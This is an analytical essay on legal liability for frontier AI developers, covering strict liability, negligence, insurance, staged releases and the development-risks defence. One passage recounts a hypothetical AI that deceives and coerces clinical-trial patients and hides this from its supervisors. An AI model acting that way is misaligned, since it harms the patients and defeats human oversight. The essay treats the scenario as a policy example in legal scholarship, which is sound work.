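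Sharkey also values lawsuits for the information they produce. US regulators approve drugs on the basis of clinical trials, but some dangers appear only after a much larger and more varied population has taken them. The Supreme Court has observed that lawsuits uncover unknown drug hazards and give manufacturers a reason to disclose them promptly. Regulators can then use that information to impose new requirements. Legislators do not yet know enough about AI to write good safety rules, so Sharkey would use product liability in the meantime and keep it after regulation is introduced. There is a separate dispute about whether the fear of lawsuits suppresses more information than the lawsuits produce.

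She thinks product law can also deal with products that other people alter. She cites a Supreme Court case holding that a turbine's maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another firm had added. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to warn or add safeguards once it learned that users were adapting the model to produce sexual images of children. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that the developer should pay when it had no reason to suspect carelessness. Both positions depend on what the developer had reason to expect.

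Sharkey has since moved away from a single rule. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that different uses of AI call for different regimes: negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation. Logue also treats kinds of AI differently in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. For some, he proposes a federal compensation scheme like the one for workplace injuries, with fixed benefits and no need to sue. For financial and legal AI, he would keep existing tort principles, including a heightened duty of care. Matching the regime to the use seems more promising than arguing over one rule for every model, but the same frontier model may be used for tutoring, diagnosis and financial advice, so its developer would have to plan for several regimes at once.

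### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

All these arguments are harder to apply to a catastrophe, because the developer may be judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses whichever release is more profitable. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

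In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a developer has assets of $5 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The risk is 2 per cent without a safety regime, 1 per cent with a basic regime costing $10 million, 0.5 per cent with an advanced one costing $50 million, and 0.1 per cent with a comprehensive one costing $200 million. Ramakrishnan does not work out what each regime would cost the firm or society, so the totals in this table are a calculation added to his example.

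| Regime | Cost of regime | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | $2,000m | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | $1,000m | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | $200m | $400m | $205m |

The last column adds the cost of each regime to the firm's expected loss of its $5 billion. For example, the basic regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the firm chooses the basic one.

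Under negligence, the firm's choice depends on what courts accept as reasonable care. If they accept the basic regime, the firm adopts it, spends $10 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe. If they require the advanced regime, the firm complies, because complying costs $50 million, while staying with the basic regime and risking bankruptcy costs $60 million. But if courts apply the Hand formula correctly, they will require the comprehensive regime, because its extra $150 million prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The firm would then have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it chooses the basic regime at $60 million instead. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if courts require less care than they should.

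Real courts are less predictable, so the firm would weigh its chance of losing. If it is sure to lose with the basic regime, the advanced one is worth adopting as long as it brings that chance below 40 per cent. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. On his figures, though, the incentive to adopt the comprehensive one is far too small, because the firm would spend $200 million to save at most $60 million.

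Still, courts may well settle on an intermediate standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests that courts may treat a voluntary risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, along with developers' own safety commitments, as evidence of reasonable practice. A company's general counsel could then tell its executives that meeting those standards offers some protection from ruin. Ramakrishnan points out that the counsel could not make that argument under strict liability.

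The size of the firm matters more than the choice between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the advanced regime becomes the cheapest for a firm with more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive regime for one with more than $37.5 billion to lose. Under negligence, if courts correctly required the comprehensive regime, a firm would comply once it had more than $30 billion to lose. A technology giant could have reason to adopt the comprehensive regime under either rule, while a smaller rival with an equally dangerous model would not.

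### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance is one way to make a small firm behave like a large one. Weil would make developers carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. A developer that did deploy would pay for the risk at that point, long before any lawsuit, and the insurer would have its own reasons to be cautious.

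If the law capped liability in the example at $40 billion and required insurance for all of it, with premiums equal to the expected payout, the premium would be $400 million with the basic regime, $200 million with the advanced one and $40 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of each regime brings the totals to $410 million, $250 million and $240 million. The firm would therefore choose the comprehensive regime, even though its policy covered only a fifth of the harm.

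That depends on whether the insurer can tell the regimes apart. If it charged every developer the same premium, the basic regime would again be the cheapest. Insurers have long records of house fires and car crashes, but none of AI catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to respond to most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it distinguishes these from catastrophic risks.

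*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability regime modeled on nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap developers' liability well above what they could pay by themselves and require them to carry insurance. The cap and the exclusion of other defendants are meant to make the risk insurable and keep premiums affordable. Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the most extreme risks.

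A $40 billion cap works in the $200 billion example because the better regimes make the catastrophe less likely. It would give an insurer no reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one, because both exceed the cap and are equally likely. Limits on how widely a dangerous model spreads may reduce the size of a disaster more than its probability, so an insurer whose losses are capped would have little reason to reward them.

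Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for ordinary accidents could make people safer but still leave them worse off, if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth.

### Damages for near misses

Weil also proposes to address insolvency by punishing near misses. Nobody can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so he would make the developer pay for the risk of such a disaster when its model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

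*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and conceals this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil would send part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

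Existing law does not allow this in most cases. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, and that some precedents support high multiples. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury will at least have seen how the system failed.

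The $2 billion award is large enough only if every deployment that carries such a risk produces a near miss. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion, and each award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full cost. Weil recognises the general problem and calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten near misses, only ten times that amount. The developer with $5 billion could pay for the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe only if near misses were at least 40 times as common as catastrophes.

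Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. A company could train its agents never to deceive patients in clinical trials without changing whatever made them willing to deceive. In an online discussion, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes the problem and says the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk rise and fall together. Courts would find that very hard to measure. He accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

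## How liability changes the timing and width of a release

Suppose a developer has a hosted model ready to release, with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. If everyone got the model at once, the flaw would cause $2 billion of harm. If a small group got it first, the flaw would cause $100 million of harm at that stage, and the developer would have an 80 per cent chance of noticing and fixing it before releasing the model more widely. The delay would cost the developer $60 million.

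Immediate release has an expected harm of $200 million. Staging cuts this to $50 million, of which $10 million comes from the first stage and $40 million from the 2 per cent chance that the flaw exists and nobody notices it.

### Staging under strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer that pays for all the harm will stage the release, because it spends $60 million to save $150 million in damages. A developer that expects to pay for only 30 per cent of the harm would save just $45 million by staging, so it releases at once. Staging is worthwhile only if the developer expects to pay for at least 40 per cent of the harm.

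Under negligence, a court applying the Hand formula would compare the $60 million burden of staging with the $150 million reduction in expected harm and find immediate release careless. A developer that stages owes nothing, even for the $50 million of expected harm that remains, so staging saves it all the damages it would otherwise pay. If the developer would pay for 30 per cent of the expected harm from immediate release, staging both costs and saves $60 million, and any higher share makes staging worthwhile. Negligence can therefore induce staging at a lower share than strict liability can. But victims also have more to prove under negligence. If that lowers the share from 30 to 25 per cent, the developer will release immediately, because it would expect to pay only $50 million in damages, less than the cost of staging.

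Suppose the delay also costs users $120 million, because they go without a model that is worth more to them than they pay for it. Staging then costs $180 million in all and prevents $150 million of harm, so immediate release is better for society. Under strict liability, the developer still stages the release, because it compares the $150 million of harm with its own $60 million cost and ignores the users' loss. Under negligence, a court that counts the users' loss will find immediate release reasonable. If the court counts only the developer's costs, it will find immediate release negligent, which again leads the developer to stage.

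The table gives the developer's expected cost, including damages, for staged and immediate release. The last row shows these costs if the court counts the users' loss.

| Situation | Better for society | Strict liability (staged / immediate) | Negligence (staged / immediate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | Staging | $110m / $200m | $60m / $200m |
| Developer expects to pay 30 per cent | Staging | $75m / $60m | $60m / $60m |
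| Developer pays for all harm, and delay costs users $120m | Immediate release | $110m / $200m | $60m / $0 |

The need to prove causation can also weaken the incentive that negligence law gives developers to stage a release. Victims normally have to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented their injuries, which is easy if a first stage catches the flaw 80 per cent of the time. If it catches the flaw only 40 per cent of the time, staging costs $60 million and still cuts expected harm by $70 million, so a careful developer would stage the release. But no victim could show that staging would probably have prevented her injury. Unless the court relaxed the rule, as Judge Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz*, the developer could skip the first stage and pay no damages.

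### Optimistic developers and the size of the first stage

These calculations assume that the developer knows the odds. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that is more optimistic about its algorithm than the rest of society. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone, or test it on a limited group first and then decide whether to release it more widely. They find that taxes based on expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the right amount of testing, because the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes.

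Strict liability works much like a tax on actual harm, so it should have the same weakness. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of a flaw is 3 per cent, it expects staging to save $45 million, so it releases at once, even though it would have to pay for all the harm. A court could correct this by charging a third more than the harm done, but the court would have to know how optimistic the developer had been. Guerreiro and colleagues would instead let a regulator decide whether to require a limited test first and, after seeing the results, whether to allow a wider release.

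Their model also helps determine how many users the first stage should include. Harm to outsiders rises in proportion to the number of users, *μ*, but the probability of learning about the harm is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users at which learning is certain and *α* is less than one. If *α* is 0.5, a release to a quarter of *κ* users gives a 50 per cent chance of learning about the harm. A small first stage therefore yields a lot of information for the harm it does. Strict liability gives the developer a direct reason to keep the stage small, because the developer pays for any harm that results, whereas under negligence it pays only if a court finds that the stage was wider than was reasonable.

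Economists disagree about whether caution requires slower adoption. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman favours delay because it assumes that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that they learn from real use, which generally favours faster adoption. Guerreiro and colleagues add that this holds when adoption is reversible. The argument therefore has some force for hosted models, which a developer can withdraw, but it is a poor argument for releasing open weights quickly.

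### Early access for defenders

The first stage in the example is a test of the model. A developer may also stage the release of a model that works as intended, to give other people time to protect themselves from it. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release timing as a game in which a developer decides when attackers and defenders each get the model. The defender's outcome depends on how far its abilities exceed or fall short of the attacker's. A defender has to build and test a repair for a weakness, while an attacker only has to work out how to exploit it, so giving both sides the same model at the same time speeds up the attacker more. The developer gave the defender a head start in 80 to 95 per cent of the simulated cases. The inputs came partly from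 a method that uses language models in place of a panel of experts, so the percentages are weak evidence about real developers. Liability is one way to align the developer's private cost of delay with society's interests, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies liability directly, but as it affects the defender. In its setup, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown weaknesses. The bank repairs the ones it finds, and the attacker needs only one to break in. The bank can get access to the AI model before the attacker does, and liability for a breach determines how hard the bank works during that time.

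Gans shows why making the bank pay for all the harm can be wasteful. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry to find a weakness before it disappears. Suppose full liability leads the bank to spend another $10 million on defence, which would reduce expected harm by $15 million if the attacker did not speed up. If the attacker hurries and harm falls by only $6 million, society loses $4 million. Partial liability would have avoided some of that spending.

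The attacker cannot hurry until he has the model, so a longer period of exclusive access justifies liability at least as high as a shorter period would. If the bank starts with few weaknesses, the case Gans analyses most fully, full liability is best once the period is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the model, and what they lose by waiting can make a shorter period with partial liability preferable.

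When liability and timing are chosen together, the case for a short wait and weak liability gets stronger as general access becomes more valuable. That points to immediate release when general access is worth a great deal compared with the harm from breaches, withholding the model when access is worth little, and staging access in between. Gans also finds that if models get better at helping both sides search, staging becomes the best choice in more situations, although the period of exclusive access need not get longer.

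A developer that fears lawsuits may give banks and software companies early access, but that does little good if they have no strong reason to use the extra time to strengthen their defenses. This complicates the usual argument for making developers liable. Courts would have to consider the legal duties of these companies as well as the developer's.

### Tracing harm to open and hosted models

When a criminal uses a hosted model to commit fraud, the developer's servers can record the account, the requests and the model version. A victim who sues can ask for those records in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. If the criminal used a downloaded model instead, the victim may have only a fraudulent e-mail that any of several models could have written. If the police seize the criminal's computer, they may find a copy that several other people have altered, and the developer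 can argue that one of them introduced the flaw.

Some harm from open-weight models is still easy to trace. A family that finds a chatbot's conversations on a dead relative's laptop can probably work out which model wrote them. Tracing is hardest when the person using the model is a stranger who wants to stay hidden. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that hosting also has a drawback, because it can expose users' prompts to the provider.

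When harm is hard to trace, the riskier release can cost the developer less. Suppose the developer in the example could also release the model's weights. It could not repair copies already downloaded, so assume the flaw would do $3 billion of harm, or $300 million in expectation. Assume too that strict liability applies to both kinds of release, and that victims recover half of their losses from a hosted model but only a tenth from an open one. A staged hosted release then costs the developer $85 million, with $60 million from the delay and $25 million in damages. An immediate hosted release costs $100 million. An open release costs $30 million, although its expected harm is six times that of the staged release.

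The developer would still host the model if hosting earned at least $55 million more than open release, as it probably does for the leading companies. The distortion matters more for a firm that earns little from hosting and gives models away to attract customers for its other products or services.

Supporters of open models see liability working in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that uncertain liability rules favour closed developers, who control how people use their models and can comply more easily. This is a fair point about large, visible disasters, which investigators would work hard to trace. In the example, open release costs more than staged hosting once victims recover more than about 28 per cent of their losses. Liability may therefore deter open release of a model that could cause one such disaster, but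 may do little to deter release of a model that leads to thousands of anonymous frauds.

### Why developers have staged releases

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and the full model in November. In a report that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said it held back the larger versions because of "concerns about the potential for misuse". People could download each version once it was released, so the staging limited how powerful a model the public had but didn't limit who could use it.

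In April 2026 Anthropic kept a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to chosen partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), about 50 organisations got access, including Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, and had turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had equally capable models.

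In Gans's model, the purpose of early access is to let companies repair their software. Guerreiro and colleagues instead describe Glasswing as a way for Anthropic to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. Glasswing could serve both purposes, but they call for different partners. A company that maintains important software is a good choice for repairing it, but its engineers are unlikely to discover how the model affects a lonely teenager.

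How much the head start achieves depends on how many weaknesses there are to find. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos said that the optimistic view is that the pool of flaws is huge but finite, and the pessimistic view is that each new model will reveal kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. In the pessimistic case, defenders would need a head start with every new model. Smaller organisations may not get one. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* objects that restricted access favours the largest firms and leaves some defenders behind. Those defenders' losses should be counted with the $120 million that delay costs users in the example, and a developer that looks only at its own expected damages may well ignore them.

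OpenAI had introduced its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for potentially high-risk security work, companies could request access for whole teams, and some researchers could apply to an invitation-only programme. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it said that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's hacking abilities to cause serious damage.

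The US government also influenced releases that summer. *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down* explains that, in an order of 2 June, the government disclaimed any power to license models but invited developers to give it up to 30 days of early access. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that the administration then appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to its Sol model. On 30 June, the administration lifted the export restrictions on Fable after Anthropic changed the model's protections.

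In these explanations, OpenAI and Anthropic cited misuse and the need to give defenders time, but not liability. Liability may still have played a part, because a company has little to gain from announcing that it fears lawsuits, and victims might sue over the sort of "serious damage" Anthropic described. But OpenAI staged GPT-2 years before families began suing over chatbots, so developers clearly can have other motives. These releases show that developers will sometimes accept delay, but not that liability made them do so.

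### Drug trials

Drug companies also give a new product to a few people before many, but a regulator sets the stages. The California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), a decision about HIV drugs, describes them. After laboratory and animal tests, a phase I trial gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people to check its dosage and basic safety. About 70 per cent of drugs go on to phase II, which tests whether the drug works and looks for common short-term side effects in up to several hundred patients. About a third of phase II drugs reach phase III, which involves several hundred to several thousand people and lasts one to four years. Only 25 to 30 per cent of phase III drugs do well enough for the company to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

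Small trials often miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 80 people has about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one case, compared with about 95 per cent for a trial of 3,000. An AI developer that tests a model with a few dozen partners has the same problem, although each partner may use the model many thousands of times.

A drug company has to complete these stages whatever it expects to pay in lawsuits, because it cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. Drug trials are therefore evidence that staging finds problems, but they don't tell us whether liability causes companies to stage releases. An AI developer usually decides for itself who takes part, how long a stage lasts and what result would stop the release. Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal would move AI closer to the drug model, which regulators have also partly followed with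 driverless cars.

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to the design of prescription drugs. It feared that strict liability would lead companies to keep useful drugs off the market until science could reveal more of their side effects. This is the same problem as in the example where delay costs users $120 million.

### Liability for waiting too long

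The Gilead litigation raised the opposite complaint, that a company had held back a safer product. Gilead sold an HIV drug called TDF, which the FDA approved in 2001. It was also developing a related drug, TAF, and compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 patients. It stopped work on TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015. According to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, about 24,000 people claimed injuries from TDF, including kidney and bone damage. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and delayed it to protect TDF's sales until the patent neared its end. Gilead denied this and said the early trial had not shown TAF to be better.

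The plaintiffs accepted that TDF was not defective and sued for negligence. An appeals court allowed the claim in 2024, but the California Supreme Court rejected it on 3 August 2026. The majority reasoned that a company cannot know from early trials that a new drug is safer. TAF might have failed in phase III, the FDA might have refused it, and doctors might have gone on prescribing TDF. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million. The majority also feared that companies would neglect diseases with no treatment in order to make small improvements to existing drugs.

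Justice Evans dissented, calling the result "sweeping immunity". She argued that juries already judge complicated technical decisions in medical malpractice and asbestos cases, and should decide what Gilead knew. She also thought the majority's reasoning would protect a company even if it delayed a drug after phase III trials. This objection is serious because the company might by then have good evidence that the new drug was safer.

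A frontier developer could face a similar claim if it keeps a safer model in limited testing for six months and the older model injures someone in the meantime. The court's decision helps the developer, but perhaps only a little. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the reasoning depends heavily on the fact that TAF was unapproved and not fully tested. A developer normally needs no such approval, and it can move every user of a hosted model to a new version at once. The injured user could also argue that the old model was defective because a safer design was feasible, an argument the Gilead plaintiffs had given up. The court did not decide what other industries owe, although it worried that people might sue carmakers for not introducing automatic braking sooner.

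Users who miss the benefits of a new model because its release is delayed have an even weaker claim. In the example, nobody could realistically sue for the $120 million that delay costs users, but people injured by the flaw could sue. A developer that thinks mainly about lawsuits therefore has more reason to fear releasing too early than too late.

The decision may also make it harder to sue over a release that was too wide. The majority doubted that a manufacturer can be negligent towards users of a product that has no defect, and Chief Justice Guerrero would have ruled that out entirely. In the example, victims could probably point to the hidden flaw as a defect. It would be harder to find a defect in a powerful hacking model that did exactly what its users asked. If such a model is a product, a California court might reject the argument that the developer should have given it to fewer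 people at first. The majority left room for traditional claims, including one like the Pennsylvania case about a drug too harmful for anyone to use. But that exception may not help if the model is dangerous with the public but safe with 50 vetted partners, since some people can then use it safely.

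## The defence that a risk could not have been discovered

A developer sued over a hidden flaw may argue that nobody could have found it in time. European law calls this the development-risks defence. American law has no separate defence of this kind, but most states reach a similar result by making the maker's knowledge part of the definition of a defect.

The defence could determine whether a developer has a financial incentive to stage a release. In the earlier example of a hosted model that might have a hidden flaw, a developer under strict liability staged the release only if it expected to pay for at least 40 per cent of the harm. If the defence succeeded in more than 60 per cent of such cases, whether or not the release was staged, the developer would expect to pay for less than that and would lose the incentive, even if victims won on every other point.

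### What counts as knowledge

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". This is hard because it requires proving a negative. The court considers the state of knowledge when the product reached the market or first went into use, or while it was within the manufacturer's control.

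The 1985 directive did not use the word "objective", but the European Court of Justice had already read it as setting an objective test. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 based the defence on what a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability back into negligence, but it lost in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, the British wording did not conflict with the directive because the Act told judges to interpret it consistently with European law.

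Britain won, but the Court interpreted the defence strictly. A producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge that exists, even if the producer did not know of it and nobody in the industry uses it. However, that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it unfair to expect a European manufacturer to know of it. He also thought that an isolated scientific opinion, if accessible, could be enough to defeat the defence, even when most experts disagreed with it.

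This standard is harder on a developer than the Hand formula. Suppose a known test would reveal a flaw, but would cost $50 million and prevent only $5 million of expected harm. A careful developer would skip the test and not be negligent. Under the directive's wording, it would still lose the defence because the flaw could have been discovered.

### Known dangers that nobody can detect

*A Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* (Best, 2002) notes that courts had rarely examined the defence in detail before 2001. That year, an English judge had to decide whether it applies when everyone in a field knows of a danger but nobody can tell which items carry it.

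In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the blood authority could have avoided the risk. He also rejected the development-risks defence because, according to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, the risk was known, so it did not matter that nobody could detect it in an individual product. Mondaq's *hepatitis c judgment* summarises the position as being that, once the risk was known, the producer supplied blood at its own risk. The 114 successful claimants stood to receive more than £6 million.

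Burton drew on a 1995 German decision, which BIICL's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another* lists among his authorities. A mineral-water bottle had exploded and injured a child. Germany's highest civil court refused the defence because bottlers knew that hairline cracks could make bottles burst, even though inspection could not find every crack. A Dutch court, by contrast, accepted the defence in a 1999 case about HIV-infected blood, because no available test would have found the virus in that donation. Later English judges have disagreed with Burton about whether avoidability matters when a court decides whether a product is defective, but his reading of the defence itself has held up better.

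Another English case, *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), concerned a danger that nobody had thought about. A twelve-year-old boy was fastening a sleeping bag to a pushchair when its elastic strap sprang back, and the buckle blinded him in one eye. The seller argued that no one had reported such an accident before. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence because anyone could have found the danger by stretching the strap. It also doubted that a lack of accident reports was relevant to scientific and technical knowledge. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if a few hours of ordinary conversation with its chatbot would have revealed the problem.

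### Thalidomide and the German rule for medicines

The European argument over the defence began with thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold the drug from 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It damaged the limbs and organs of unborn children, and about 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide before the company withdrew it in Germany in late 1961. Families who sued had to show that the manufacturers had been careless, and the manufacturers replied that nobody at the time expected a sedative to harm a foetus. Historians still disagree about whether proper tests would have revealed the danger.

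In Britain, the Pearson Commission, a royal commission on compensation for injury, recommended in 1978 that strict liability should have no such defence. It warned that the defence would leave a gap through which "the victims of another thalidomide disaster might easily slip". The British government wanted the defence anyway, and the 1985 directive was a compromise that included it but let each country leave it out. The next year, an MP asked why British manufacturers should have a defence that Belgium and France were refusing to give their own, and that Germany was refusing for medicines (Hansard, 1986). Belgium and France both later adopted the defence, though France did not allow it for products taken from the human body.

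Germany had dealt with medicines separately, in a 1976 act. Under the act, a drug company is liable if a properly used drug has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable, even if those effects could not have been discovered when the company sold it. In exchange, the act caps the company's liability, though it also requires the company to hold insurance or similar cover. The 2024 directive leaves this arrangement in place because it preserves rights under special national schemes that existed on 30 July 1985.

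The German scheme shows that a country can make a research-heavy industry pay for undiscoverable harm without destroying it. The scheme is weaker evidence about AI, because drug companies sell approved products whose side effects mostly reach the people who take them, so an insurer can at least estimate how many patients there will be. There is no comparable limit on the number of people harmed if a model helps someone attack a power grid.

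### American courts and the state of the art

American judges argued over the same issue under the name "state of the art". The phrase can mean what an industry usually does, the safest technology available, or what anyone could have known about a danger. Only the last meaning corresponds to the European defence.

Liability for unknowable dangers reached its high point in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1982. Workers had become ill from asbestos, and the manufacturers argued that for much of the period nobody knew it was dangerous at the levels the workers breathed. The court held that this was no defence to a strict liability claim for failure to warn. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that paying for undiscovered hazards would lead them to do more safety research, and that juries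 would be confused by arguments about what scientists could have known decades earlier. It also said that what is knowable at any time depends partly on how much the industry has spent on finding out. This last point applies well to frontier AI, since the developers themselves do much of the research on how their models fail.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The case concerned an antibiotic that had permanently discoloured a child's teeth. The court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about when it sold the drug. But it judged the company by the standard of an expert in the field and required the company to prove that the information had not been available, which is close to the European arrangement. Elsewhere in the United States, the plaintiff usually has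 to prove that the danger was knowable.

California reached a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case. A manufacturer must warn of risks that were known, or knowable in light of the best scientific knowledge that prevailed and was generally recognised at the time. The court still distinguished this duty from negligence. If a company reasonably decides not to warn because its own tests contradict the prevailing view that its product is dangerous, it may escape a negligence claim, but it can still be strictly liable. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not rely on its own reassuring test results if independent researchers generally thought the model was dangerous. A single preprint identifying the risk would probably not defeat the defence in California, though it might in Europe under Tesauro's approach.

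Massachusetts was one of the last states to hold manufacturers liable for failing to warn of risks they could not have discovered. It dropped that rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Manufacturers there must now warn only of risks that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could have revealed beforehand. The plaintiff still kept her award because the jury had also found the company negligent. The 1998 *Restatement* likewise defines design and warning defects in terms of foreseeable risks.

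American developers may therefore have more protection than European developers from liability for unknowable dangers. A defendant in Massachusetts has a good argument if a test exists but would have been unreasonable to run. The European text provides no defence in that case.

### Who should pay for what nobody knew

Supporters of the defence argue that liability for undiscoverable risks has no deterrent effect on how firms design products, because a firm cannot guard against a danger nobody can imagine. They add that it affects what firms are willing to sell. New products carry most of the unknown risks, so this liability falls hardest on innovation, including products that are safer than the ones they would replace. Insurers also dislike risks they cannot describe. Jones Day reports that Sweden and Germany justify their plans to keep the defence on these grounds, saying it keeps insurance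 prices predictable and preserves the incentive to innovate.

The best reply to this defence is that ignorance is partly a choice. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines this choice. Suppose, for example, that there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $300 million of harm. A safeguard would prevent the harm but costs $10 million, more than the $6 million of expected harm, so it makes sense to release the model without it. But for $1 million, the developer could run a study that shows for certain whether the flaw exists. It would then need the safeguard only if the study found the flaw, which reduces the safeguard's expected cost to $200,000. Together, the study and safeguard would have an expected cost of $1.2 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm.

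Under strict liability without the defence, the developer runs the study because it saves $4.8 million. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court examines. If the court asks only whether the release was reasonable given what the developer knew, the developer wins without the study, which would be a waste of money. If the court also asks whether the developer should have investigated, skipping the study is careless, and the developer again has a reason to run it. But a court can judge a safeguard more easily than research that nobody did.

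In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), Ben-Shahar considers whether courts should judge a product by what people knew at the time of sale or at the time of trial. In the example, if the flaw turns out to be real, a court using hindsight compares a $10 million safeguard with $300 million of harm and finds the design defective. This may seem unfair to a developer that made a sensible decision, but the prospect of such a ruling would lead a well-informed developer to pay for the study. The developer still would not buy the safeguard without the study's results, because its expected damages are only $6 million. Hindsight can also help defendants, because a missing safeguard is not a defect if later research shows that the danger did not exist.

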